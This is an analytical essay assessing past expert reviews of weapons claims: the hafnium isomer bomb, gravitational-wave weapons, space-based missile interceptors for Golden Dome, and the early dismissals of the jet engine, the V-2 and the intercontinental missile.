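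By then Collins had moved to SPring-8, a synchrotron in Japan, and reported an increase of four standard deviations at just under 10 keV. He proposed that the atom's electrons passed the energy to the nucleus, but the Moscow theorist Evgenii Tkalya calculated that this process was many powers of ten too weak. Collins's group also reported new gamma rays that the normal decay does not produce. The Argonne team reanalyzed its data to check these later claims too. In *Search for X-Ray Induced Decay of the 31-y Isomer of 178Hf*, Ahmad, Gemmell and colleagues set limits on triggering 10,000 to 100,000 times below the published claims and found no sign of the new gamma rays.

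James Carroll's null results may be the most persuasive, because he had worked with Collins and had good reason to want the effect to be real. After leaving the group, he ran several experiments with new collaborators and found no sign of the effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, reviewed the evidence in 2002 and concluded that the 1999 paper "should not have passed peer review".

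### The programme after the verdict

Zimmerman expected JASON's report to end the matter, but the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office for high-risk research, started a programme called Stimulated Isomer Energy Release. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) lists its aims: a trigger that would return more than 50 times the energy put in, an affordable way to make the isomer, and a route to a chain reaction. In spring 2004, DARPA cut the programme's $30 million budget for 2004 and 2005 roughly in half.

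At the end of 2002 DARPA also set up the Hafnium Isomer Production Panel, whose members discussed new accelerators for making the isomer in bulk. Producers would then have had to separate it from ordinary hafnium-178. That would be very hard, because the difference in mass between the two is less than a thousandth of that between the uranium isotopes that bomb-makers struggle to separate. The work would be pointless if triggering was not real. Herrmannsfeldt, who sat on the panel, begged its chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team to the first meeting. He told Physics Today that the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". Collins did attend, and told the panel that the Argonne work was "without merit". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other members asked for a quick independent review of the triggering evidence, with Koonin and Zimmerman among their supporters.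 They had not got one by May 2004.

The programme's defenders had a case. Collins had helped to show in the 1980s that photons can trigger a different isomer, tantalum-180, although those photons carry 2.8 MeV each and the effect has no obvious practical use. His SPring-8 results looked stronger than his first ones. The possible benefit was enormous, and supporters pointed out that Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. In 2004 DARPA said that it was now paying only for "rigorous and reproducible" tests of the basic effect. A modest test of an unlikely idea can be worth funding, and JASON itself had asked for one. Planning for mass production after two such tests had failed is much harder to defend.

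Journalists and Congress had more effect on funding than the reviewers did. In spring 2004 the Washington Post's magazine ran a cover story on the bomb by Sharon Weinberger, who had used Zimmerman as a source. That year the House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to end the programme, citing the failure of "distinguished scientists" to repeat the triggering experiment. It was especially sceptical of research on production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. The Senate committee instead wanted a smaller effort in basic research. Zimmerman wrote that within months the law barred the Pentagon from spending money on isomers.

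In 2019 Zimmerman gave JASON's review much of the credit for saving tens of millions of dollars, according to POGO. But the ban came about five years after the review, and in his 2007 account he gave more credit to the press: "I thought we had killed the hafnium bomb with laughter."

Even then the work continued, apparently with money from the Energy Department. Its supporters planned a decisive test at Brookhaven National Laboratory and invited critics to comment on the design. Zimmerman recalled that the critics had to promise to accept a positive result if the organisers followed their suggestions, but he mentioned no promise from the organisers to accept a negative one.

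He suggested taking data with the target in and out of the beam, and with ordinary hafnium in place of the isomer. A computer would control the switching so that the experimenters would not know which they were measuring, a practice called blinding. Blinding matters most when the expected signal is a few per cent, because people who know which data should show an effect can easily, without intending to deceive, keep adjusting the equipment or the background level until it appears. Richard Garwin, a member of the JASON panel, had already asked how Collins chose the background level in his SPring-8 data.

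Zimmerman wrote that the organisers rejected all his suggestions. He named Pat McDaniel as the test's leader, and *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction* (Hsu, Talbert and Ward, 2017) lists a P. McDaniel as a co-author of the 1999 paper. If they are the same person, the test was not independent either. The organisers had not published their results when Zimmerman wrote in 2007, although he quoted a letter in which the production panel's chairman called the test a great success. A success claimed from an unblinded test with unpublished results should carry very little weight against published null results with stated limits.

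### High-frequency gravitational waves

JASON had a simpler task in 2008, when it dismissed military uses for high-frequency gravitational waves, because there was no disputed measurement to repeat and it could rely on theory alone. Gravity is extremely weak. The first gravitational waves that physicists detected, in 2015, came from two merging black holes and changed the length of a 4 km detector by much less than the width of a proton. Any machine that people could build would produce far weaker waves. The black holes' waves had a low frequency, but gravity is no stronger at high frequencies.

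This verdict had no deadline, so a single working device at any time would prove it wrong. None has appeared in public in 18 years, so the verdict counts as a correct dismissal so far.

JASON added that "hypothetical threats" of this kind generally need independent scientific vetting, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The hafnium case supports this advice. Officials could not see inside the Russian site, and their worry about it became an argument for an American programme. Physicists could judge the threat without access to the site by testing in Illinois whether X-rays can trigger hafnium, since the result would also hold in Russia.

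### Why the verdict changed so little

JASON's answers on hafnium count as a correct dismissal. The 20-year deadline passed in 2019, and nobody has publicly shown either a useful quantity of the isomer or a way to set it off. The verdict can be scored even though the Pentagon cancelled its programme, because independent teams had already tested the effect itself.

Some of the checks were more conclusive than others. Nuclear theory made the claim very unlikely but didn't rule out an unknown process involving electrons. The synchrotron tests made such a process much less likely, but only for the X-ray energies and samples they covered, and Collins could always propose others. The energy budget was the hardest to dispute, because it showed that the weapon would fail even if his figures were right. It also needed only multiplication, so an official with no training in physics could have followed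 it.

None of this obliged DARPA to stop. JASON's client was the arms control side of the government, which had no say over DARPA's budget. Officials who did control money saw two groups of physicists contradicting each other. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report written after both Argonne tests, noted that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the effect was real. When one agency lost interest, supporters could go to another or propose a different trigger.

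In 2008 staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for another assessment, of Russian claims that neutrons could trigger the energy release that X-rays had not. Hartouni (2011), in *Role of nuclear physics research in nuclear nonproliferation, stewardship and homeland security*, quoted his team's conclusion that storing energy in isomers was "impractical". Nine years later Hsu and colleagues were still proposing experiments with neutrons and gamma rays. They argued that a large enough lump of isomer would sustain a chain reaction, however rarely gamma rays triggered a decay. But Herrmannsfeldt had calculated more than a decade earlier that electrons would absorb nearly all the photons first, in which case a larger lump would not help.

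## Have studies of missile interceptors in space held up?

Anti-missile rockets, unlike the hafnium bomb, rest on undisputed physics, and officials have often concluded that only routine engineering remains. In 1961 Richard Morse, the US Army's director of research and development, testified to Congress about Nike Zeus, a plan to destroy incoming Soviet warheads with nuclear-armed rockets. He said he knew of no competent technical person who questioned a "single facet" of it. In 1966 the army secretary, Stanley Resor, said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X, and that he foresaw "only minor design fixes". According to Lin, who quotes both men, only one site opened. It started operating near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975 and shut within months because of its cost and doubts about how it would cope with a large attack.

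Morse and Resor were speaking for the army's own programme, so their assurances do not count as expert technical reviews. They may have been right about the hardware, since the army did build a site. But an opponent with hundreds of missiles could overwhelm it, even if every part worked well.

Outside panels have since assessed a more ambitious idea, placing interceptors in orbit to ram missiles during the boost phase, before the missiles release warheads and decoys. The American Physical Society studied it in 2003 and 2022, with a revision in 2025, and the National Academies studied it in 2012. Their findings matter again because Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include such interceptors.

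### Two minutes to reach the missile

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) summarised the 2003 study, which they had helped to write, in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for about 170 seconds. An infrared satellite cannot detect it until it rises above any dense cloud, about 30 seconds after launch, and then needs about 15 seconds to determine the missile's heading. The defence can therefore fire 45 seconds after launch, with no time allowed for a decision. The interceptor has to hit the missile about 5 seconds before the engines stop, because after that the warhead is moving fast enough to reach its target. That gives the interceptor 120 seconds to reach the missile. Liquid-fuelled missiles climb more slowly, so the defence cannot fire until 65 seconds after launch, but they burn for four or five minutes.

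Interceptors on land or at sea often cannot get close enough in that time. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country but do not stay there. A satellite 300 km up circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so the defence needs enough satellites for a new one to arrive as each one leaves.

A rough calculation shows how many. An interceptor that flies at 4 km/s for 120 seconds reaches 480 km. Dividing the area of the whole sphere on which the satellites travel by the area of the circle that each one covers gives

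satellites needed = 4 × (orbit radius ÷ reach)²

The orbit's radius, measured from the Earth's centre, is about 6,700 km, so the answer is about 800. Each satellite would be within reach of a given launch site for less than two minutes a day on average.

The 2003 study used the same speed and flight time but arrived at 1,600 interceptors. Its interceptors took about 40 seconds to reach full speed, which shortened their reach by about 80 km. The circles they cover also have to overlap to leave no gaps, so the defence typically has two interceptors in range when it needs one.

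Because the number of interceptors needed depends on the square of their reach, even short delays raise it sharply. The American Physical Society calculated in 2025 that allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would raise the number from 1,600 to 3,600. Salvos raise it further. Other satellites take about 200 seconds to fill the gaps that fired interceptors leave, so stopping ten missiles launched within about three minutes takes ten times as many satellites as stopping one.

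Later studies made different assumptions. According to a comparison by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, the National Academies chose a faster interceptor (5 km/s) and accepted that it would sometimes have no shot at a solid-fuelled missile. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices policies for Congress, estimated what Golden Dome would need to engage ten missiles at once. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) modelled several attacks, including one by four missiles that burn for only 100 seconds.

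| Study | Attack | Time from launch to firing | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleppner and colleagues | one solid-fuelled missile | 45 seconds | 1,600 |
| National Academies, 2012 | one liquid-fuelled missile, or a 70% chance of a shot at a solid-fuelled one | 45 to 65 seconds | 1,000 |
| National Academies, 2012 | the same, with 30 seconds to decide | 75 to 95 seconds | 2,000 |
| American Physical Society | one liquid-fuelled missile | 65 seconds | 400 |
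| American Physical Society | ten liquid-fuelled missiles, with 30 seconds to decide | 95 seconds | 5,500 |
| American Physical Society | ten solid-fuelled missiles, with 30 seconds to decide | 75 seconds | 36,000 |
| CBO | ten missiles | about 15 seconds, as Lair and colleagues infer | 7,800 |
| Lair and colleagues | four missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 5,600 |

The totals differ by a factor of 90, mostly because the studies cover different attacks. The society's figures would be higher still if it had included Alaska and the northernmost cities.

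The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Frederick Lamb co-chaired the society's 2003 study and chaired the later one. David Mosher, who also worked on the 2003 study, now directs CBO's national security analysis.

Lair and colleagues provide a better check, because they used a formula published in 1990 by two supporters of space interceptors: Gregory Canavan, the leading critic of the 1987 beam-weapons study, and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. Canavan and Teller assumed that the defence would have 600 seconds to stop the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. Lair and colleagues calculated from data on a space rocket built from the SS-18 that its engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Even with another 100 seconds for releasing the warheads, the defence would have about 360 seconds at most. Correcting that assumption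 roughly triples the number of satellites the defence would need.

### A forecast about North Korea

When the 2003 study appeared, North Korea had no intercontinental missiles. The study group calculated that about 700 satellites could stop a single slow-burning, liquid-fuelled missile, but warned that such a system "could quickly become obsolete" if the opponent switched to solid fuel.

North Korea did switch to solid fuel. Its liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, not the 240 the group had assumed, so the group was somewhat too pessimistic about that type. Its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which first flew in 2023, probably burns for about 170 seconds, as the group had assumed. The society estimates that a space-based defence would take a decade or more to build. If the United States had ordered one against liquid-fuelled missiles in 2003, it would have had perhaps ten years of use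 before solid-fuelled missiles made about four times as many satellites necessary.

### How the reviews treated countermeasures

The 2003 group left countermeasures out of its numbers, which favoured the defence. A separate chapter covered only those that some country had already deployed and that North Korea could probably copy. For example, an attacker could launch decoy rockets alongside the real missile, release the warhead while the last stage was still burning, or program the missile to swerve.

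With this rule, the group avoided the kind of argument the 1987 panel had with Canavan over future shielded missiles. But the rule also excludes whatever an opponent would develop in response to the new defence, which may be the greater threat.

An attacker's obvious response is to build a missile that burns faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5% heavier. If the defence fires after 30 seconds, cutting the burn time from 170 to 100 seconds halves the interceptors' reach and quadruples the number of satellites needed. North Korea has not shown that it can build such a missile, and Lair and colleagues included one only to show how much burn time matters.

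An opponent could also attack the satellites. In 1990 a study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the best-known plan for space interceptors originated, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. Lair and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those the study assumed. A cheaper tactic would be to launch missiles from silos first, let the defence use up the interceptors overhead, and then fire mobile missiles through the gap.

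A hit may not destroy the warhead, which is built to survive re-entry. It could keep flying and explode short of its target, perhaps in Canada. The society described this problem but did not try to solve it.

### What cheap launches have changed

Golden Dome's defenders say the old studies describe an industry that no longer exists. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that outside analysts "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, made the milder objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the programme would use.

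Launch capacity is no longer a good reason to dismiss space-based interceptors. The 2003 study estimated that a system of 1,600 satellites would weigh about 2,000 tons and that deploying it would take five to ten times the launch capacity the United States then had. SpaceX's Starlink now has about 10,500 satellites in orbit. The American Physical Society put the cost of Starlink at about $3 million a tonne, including launch, while the National Academies' prices imply $32 million to $54 million a tonne for interceptors.

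However, launches never made up most of the cost. Defense News (2025) reported that the older estimate for the National Academies' larger system was $831 billion over 20 years, of which launches accounted for up to $335 billion. When CBO applied modern launch prices in 2025, launch costs fell 86%, to $47 billion, but the total fell only 35%, to $542 billion.

The price of the satellites therefore matters more, and estimates of it vary enormously. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that CBO assumed each satellite would cost $22 million. Air resistance would bring them down after about five years, so a system lasting 20 years would need about 31,000 satellites in all. At that price, the satellites account for most of the $720 billion CBO expects the interceptors to cost.

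In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 2,000 interceptors for $25 billion, or about $12 million each including development. The navy pays about $30 million for its most advanced anti-missile interceptor. Lair and colleagues assumed only $1.3 million per interceptor, based on plans from 1991, but said that figure was unlikely to be achieved. Booz Allen's interceptors would each weigh 40 to 80 kg, but the physicist David Wright's method gives about 715 kg for a satellite whose interceptor reaches 4 km/s.

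Guetlein may have a much cheaper design, but outsiders can't check whether he does. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

Even a very cheap satellite would leave the defence at a disadvantage. The society's plan for stopping ten liquid-fuelled missiles uses 550 interceptors per missile. The society estimated that an extra missile would cost about $20 million, based on an American model. To add protection as cheaply as an opponent can add missiles, the United States would have to build and launch each interceptor for less than $40,000. The $1.3 million interceptor costs more than 30 times that before launch. The United States might accept such a ratio against North Korea, whose economy is roughly a thousandth the size of its own, but not against China.

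Better technology can also reduce the number of satellites, but the benefit is limited. If the defence fired after 30 seconds instead of 45, it would need about a fifth fewer satellites against a missile that burns for 170 seconds. Interceptors that flew at 6 km/s would cut the number by more than half, but each satellite would weigh about two and a half times as much, so the total weight in orbit would rise slightly.

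Some of the old objections have therefore held up better than others. Those about launch capacity depended on the technology of the time, and SpaceX has largely removed them. The cost of the satellites is still uncertain and could fall a long way. Stopping one missile takes hundreds or thousands of satellites because of orbital geometry, and an attacker can multiply that number by using countermeasures.

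### Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. In May 2025 he announced that it would take three years and cost $175 billion. By September 2026 the programme's goals had narrowed. Guetlein said that the first stage, due in 2028, would combine existing systems to protect against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second stage, due in 2035, would rely on new technology. He now puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while CBO estimates that everything in the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Even the system CBO costed "would not be an impenetrable shield" against Russia or China, according to its report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

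The interceptors are at an early stage. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, which included moving data from sensors to interceptors and firing spacecraft engines. Flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that passes will receive $126 million. To pass, a team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. This is much easier than hitting a missile as it accelerates, which nobody has publicly done from orbit.

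Golden Dome may not last long enough to try putting interceptors in space. Guetlein told lawmakers that he would not put space-based boost-phase interceptors into production unless they were affordable (Defense One, 2026). In November Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request for the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). Its deputy director said that work was continuing with money from the previous year (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). A former Pentagon official doubted that the programme would outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

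Earlier programmes ended before anyone could find out whether the studies were right. The first phase of Brilliant Pebbles, the plan that Canavan and Teller supported, was to put 4,600 small interceptors in orbit. Its designers wanted them to reach 6 km/s, but the interceptor in a failed 1992 test was designed for only 2 km/s. The government cancelled the plan in 1993. In the 2000s the Pentagon intended to fire a small projectile from a satellite called NFIRE, but removed the projectile after critics called this a step towards weapons in space.

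### What can be scored

The 2003 study's warning about solid fuel was correct, and the Airborne Laser later fell short on range, as the study had calculated. The study's conclusion about interceptors in space remains untested, as does the National Academies', because no country has tried to build the system that either panel described.

In its latest study, the society judged that American defences against even a few North Korean intercontinental missiles were poor and would probably remain so for 15 years, which is until 2037 counting from the original report or 2040 counting from the revision. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, added that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence without showing that any system can stop one such missile under realistic conditions. This is a good reason to doubt promises of success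 by 2028, but it doesn't show that the systems would fail realistic tests.

Those tests may never happen. Wright told Scientific American (*What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*) that the Pentagon has cut back the office that would have overseen them and exempted Golden Dome from the usual "fly before you buy" rules. If the programme declares its first stage complete in 2028 without them, outsiders will know that the equipment exists but not whether it works. A fair test would use one missile launched without warning, then several at once with decoys, and an independent office would publish the results.

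## When did experts dismiss weapons that later worked?

The critics of interceptors in space may never learn whether they were right, but the experts who dismissed the jet engine, the German V-2 rocket and the intercontinental missile were wrong. The jet engine and the V-2 had already flown when the experts gave their opinions.

Of these three cases, which people often use to argue that experts underrate new weapons, only the dismissal of the jet engine came from an outside panel. The best-known critics of the two missiles were individual government advisers, so their mistakes are weaker evidence against expert technical reviews. Even so, all three cases show which step in the reasoning failed.

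### The turbine committee of 1940

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. The remaining power can turn a shaft. In a jet engine, the gas instead rushes out of a nozzle and pushes the aircraft forward.

In 1938 Warren Noble, an American naval reserve officer, reported on the gas turbines that Swiss firms were developing for locomotives and power stations. According to Simpson and Sawyer's *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950), he was so enthusiastic that the US Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such machines could drive ships. A committee studied the question for almost two years, and the academy's report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), went to the secretary of the navy on 10 June 1940.

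The report is famous for concluding that gas turbines were hardly feasible for aeroplanes with existing materials. In the passage that later writers quote, the committee estimated that the piston engines then in use weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower. It thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15, even at the higher temperatures engineers hoped to reach soon.

A German aircraft had flown with a jet engine ten months earlier, on 27 August 1939. Its engine can be compared with the committee's figures, but a jet pushes an aircraft instead of turning a shaft, so its horsepower depends on how fast the aircraft is flying:

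horsepower = thrust in pounds × speed in miles per hour ÷ 375

The table applies this formula to the German engine and to the first British jet engine to fly, designed by Royal Air Force officer Frank Whittle. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) gives the engine weights, the British thrust and the speeds, and *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of a NASA history, gives the German thrust. The table also includes a turbine that the American company Northrop proposed two months after the committee reported, as described in McCutcheon's *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* (2023).

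| Engine | Weight | Output | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinkel jet, flown August 1939 | 785 pounds | 1,100 pounds of thrust at 300 mph | 0.9 |
| Whittle jet, flown May 1941 | 623 pounds | 850 pounds of thrust at 334 mph | 0.8 |
| Northrop turbine, proposed August 1940 | 2,500 pounds | 2,000 horsepower | 1.25 |
| Piston engines, in the committee's estimate | | | 1.1 |
| Gas turbines, in the committee's estimate | | | 13 to 15 |

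The figures for the two jets are rough, because thrust changes with speed and altitude. But even at half its rated thrust in flight, each engine would have weighed less than 2 pounds per horsepower. Whittle's engine first flew 11 months after the report, but he had been running an experimental version since April 1937.

The committee's estimate probably came from industrial machines. McCutcheon gives about 13 pounds per horsepower for the giant turbines then in use at oil refineries, and says that knowledge of them discouraged US Army planners from considering turbines for aircraft. Industrial turbines have to run for years and use little fuel, so their builders can accept a lot of weight. An aircraft engine can be lighter because it doesn't have to last nearly as long.

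According to Simpson and Sawyer, a destroyer's steam machinery weighed about 16 pounds per horsepower in 1950. A gas turbine that matched its fuel economy needed so much extra equipment that it weighed nearly as much. But turbines adapted from aircraft engines, with a life of about 500 hours, weighed 2 pounds per horsepower or less. The committee's estimate was therefore about right for the kind of turbine the navy had asked about, but it was a mistake to apply it to aircraft.

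The committee recommended that the navy start a gas-turbine programme for ships and build a test turbine able to run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit. The navy ordered its first laboratory unit that December, and gas turbines now drive many of the world's warships. The report was therefore right about ships, but it was wrong to dismiss gas turbines for aircraft, even with "existing materials", because the Germans had built their engine from materials that existed in 1939.

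### Why so many engineers agreed

Most engineers who considered gas turbines for aircraft had dismissed them. IMechE's *Dr. Griffiths and Sir Frank Whittle*, a reader's letter in a British engineering magazine, mentions that an official aeronautical committee considered gas turbines in 1920 and recommended no action. When Whittle took his idea to the Air Ministry around 1930, officials told him that no materials could withstand the conditions inside the engine, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002). In the United States, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a similar proposal in the mid-1930s and concluded that the engine would not work and would have no use even if it did.

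In his 1945 lecture *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle explained the main argument against his engine. The metals of the day limited how hot the gas could be, and so how much work the turbine could get out of it. The compressor would use much of that work, and losses in both machines would leave little or nothing over.

Efficiency was so important because a modest improvement in the turbine and compressor could make a useless engine useful. In an invented example, a perfect turbine would get 100 units of work from the hot gas and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both are only 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 65 units but the compressor needs 77, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine delivers 80 units and the compressor needs about 63, which leaves about 17.

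Whittle designed his first compressor to be 80% efficient, while the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. He thought other engineers had a "curious tendency" to treat the poor efficiencies of existing machines as inevitable. He also saw three advantages that a jet engine would have in flight:

- The air at high altitude is cold, which makes it easier to compress.
- The aircraft's forward speed does part of the compressing.
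- The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the gas's expansion, in the nozzle, avoids the turbine's losses.

The last of these was the hardest to see from experience with other turbines. Kings Norton wrote in *A Wrack Behind* that before Whittle, engineers had thought of the gas turbine only as a machine for turning a shaft.

A 1923 calculation also discouraged American engineers from pursuing jet engines. Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards compared a jet with a piston engine and propeller at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering. He found that the jet would burn about four times as much fuel, and saw "no prospect whatsoever" that it would be of practical value. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, his analysis was sound but his assumptions were wrong. He had assumed machinery as heavy as industrial turbines, and aircraft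 later flew much faster than 250 miles per hour.

The staff of the government's aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Virginia, accepted Buckingham's conclusion for more than a decade. In 1939 one of them, Eastman Jacobs, had the calculation redone, changing only the speed, to around 500 miles per hour. By April 1940 he and his colleagues agreed that jets might offer high power with little machinery. This moved them in the opposite direction from the Academy's committee, which reported two months later.

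The pessimists had some good evidence. Whittle's first engine had poor combustion, and its compressor performed far below expectations. The engine reached only 13,600 of the 17,750 revolutions per minute he had designed it for. Northrop's engineers first ran their turbine with a propeller in December 1944, when it was already obsolete, and it never flew. Army reviewers who had doubted Northrop's promises were largely right about that engine, though not about jet engines in general.

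One independent reviewer did judge Whittle's engine correctly. Before investing in it, a firm of bankers wanted an opinion from a consulting engineer, Mogens Bramson. He had helped bring the two sides together and stood to gain a small share of the business, but he gave up that claim so he could report independently. His report was wholly favourable. Unlike the officials who rejected gas turbines in general, Bramson judged Whittle's particular design.

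### Lindemann and the V-2

By the spring of 1943, British intelligence had several reports that Germany was developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), an Oxford physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe them. At a meeting with ministers in June, he argued that the rocket-like objects in aerial photographs might be dummies meant to distract attention from a more practical weapon, such as a pilotless aircraft. R. V. Jones, a former student of his who ran scientific intelligence for the air force, argued that the rocket was real.

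Jones was right. The Germans had already flown a V-2 about 190 km in a successful test in October 1942. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September 1944.

Lindemann's doubts depended heavily on what British specialists knew about rocket fuel. British military rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant also used in guns. In such a rocket, the fuel burns inside the container that holds it, so the container needs heavy walls to withstand the pressure. Specialists who started from cordite imagined either a rocket in several stages or a single-stage one weighing 60 tonnes or more. It was reasonable to doubt that the Germans could build and launch such a rocket in secret.

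But the V-2 weighed only about 13 tonnes. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, both stored in thin tanks at low pressure. Pumps forced them into a small combustion chamber, so the chamber had to be strong enough to contain the burning gas but the tanks did not. This left much more of the rocket's weight for fuel.

The standard rocket equation shows how much difference this makes:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full weight ÷ empty weight)

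Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 2 km/s, with no gravity or air resistance. If fuel makes up half the launch weight, the rocket reaches about 1.4 km/s. If fuel makes up 70%, roughly the V-2's share, it reaches about 2.4 km/s. Range rises approximately with the square of speed, so the second rocket flies about three times as far with equally powerful fuel.

The American physicist Robert Goddard had flown a small liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and by 1943 Isaac Lubbock, an engineer working for Shell, was testing an engine in England that burned petrol with liquid oxygen. Lindemann could therefore have learned that the cordite calculation might be irrelevant by asking what other fuels would allow, even without reports from spies.

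Lindemann was also right that the Germans were building a pilotless aircraft, the V-1, which reached London three months before the V-2. He doubted that a huge rocket was a sensible way to deliver explosives, and the V-2 was very poor value. According to Gainor's *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), it could carry a one-tonne warhead 320 km and fly only once, whereas a heavy bomber could drop several tonnes on each of many flights. About 1,100 V-2s reached Britain and killed about 2,700 people, or two to three per rocket.

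Lindemann mistakenly treated his judgement that the weapon was poor value as evidence that it did not exist. Germany's leaders were capable of spending a fortune on an inefficient weapon. Churchill's government did not rely on Lindemann's opinion, and British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943. The best-known account of the dispute comes from Jones, who won it, so it may make Lindemann look more stubborn than he was.

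### Bush and the intercontinental missile

Vannevar Bush had directed American military research during the war and had backed the atomic bomb after the favourable reviews of 1941. But in December 1945 he told a Senate committee that he did not think anybody "in the world knows how to" build an accurate, nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, and that he felt confident it would not happen "for a long period of time to come". Acquisition Talk's *Lessons for Today* takes these words from the historian Robert Perry, who accused Bush of ridiculing the idea.

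The first part of Bush's statement was true. The V-2 was the best long-range rocket in the world, and an intercontinental missile would have to fly about 8,000 km, or 25 times as far. It would also have to carry more than four times the load, because the Nagasaki bomb weighed over 4 tonnes.

Accuracy was also a problem. In the early 1950s the US Air Force wanted its planned missile, Atlas, to land within about 460 m (1,500 feet) of the target, or one part in 17,000 of the distance flown. V-2s often missed by 6 km or more, or about one part in 50. By these figures, Atlas had to be about 350 times as accurate as the V-2, relative to distance flown.

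The hydrogen bomb reduced that gap before anyone had built better guidance. An explosion's energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage therefore grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, or yield:

new radius ÷ old radius = (new yield ÷ old yield)^(1/3)

The Nagasaki bomb's yield was about 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb of 1,000 kilotons has 50 times the yield, and because blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, its radius is about 3.7 times as large. If the smaller bomb wrecks most buildings within 1.8 km, the larger one does so within about 6.6 km. A missile with such a bomb could miss the centre of a city by several kilometres and still destroy it.

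In late 1953 the air force asked the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by the mathematician John von Neumann, to review its long-range missiles. In its February 1954 report, the committee proposed relaxing the accuracy requirement to between two and three nautical miles (3.7 to 5.6 km), because weapon designers expected to make hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile. This lowered the required accuracy from one part in 17,000 to between one in 1,400 and one in 2,200, and cut the performance gap from a factor of about 350 to between 30 and 45.

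The larger blast explains only part of this change. Multiplying the old requirement of 460 m by 3.7 to account for the larger blast gives 1.7 km, much less than the committee allowed. The old requirement left a wide margin, since even a Nagasaki-sized bomb could miss by more than 460 m and still wreck its target. The committee's looser requirement removed most of that margin. A lighter warhead also made a much smaller missile possible, and the committee's proposals cut the missile's planned launch weight by nearly half.

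The air force made the missile a high priority in March 1954, according to Gainor. The committee had thought the United States could have one in service in six to eight years. Atlas first flew in 1957, the same year as its Soviet rival, and entered service in 1959, slightly ahead of that estimate.

Bush's forecast belongs with the verdicts that are too vague to settle, although it often appears in lists of foolish predictions. He gave no date, and Atlas entered service 14 years after his testimony. He was right if "a long period of time" means ten years, but not if it means 20. His reasoning did have a clear weakness, because it depended on the size and weight of the atomic bombs of 1945.

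Bush also objected to the cost. In his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, he argued that a country firing intercontinental rockets with ordinary explosives would exhaust itself before its enemy. The V-2 was good evidence for this. Atomic bombs would justify the expense, but they were then scarce and too valuable to entrust to an unreliable rocket. This was sensible in 1949, when the United States had perhaps 200 atomic bombs. The argument became much weaker once the country could make bombs in large numbers and a single missile could destroy a city.

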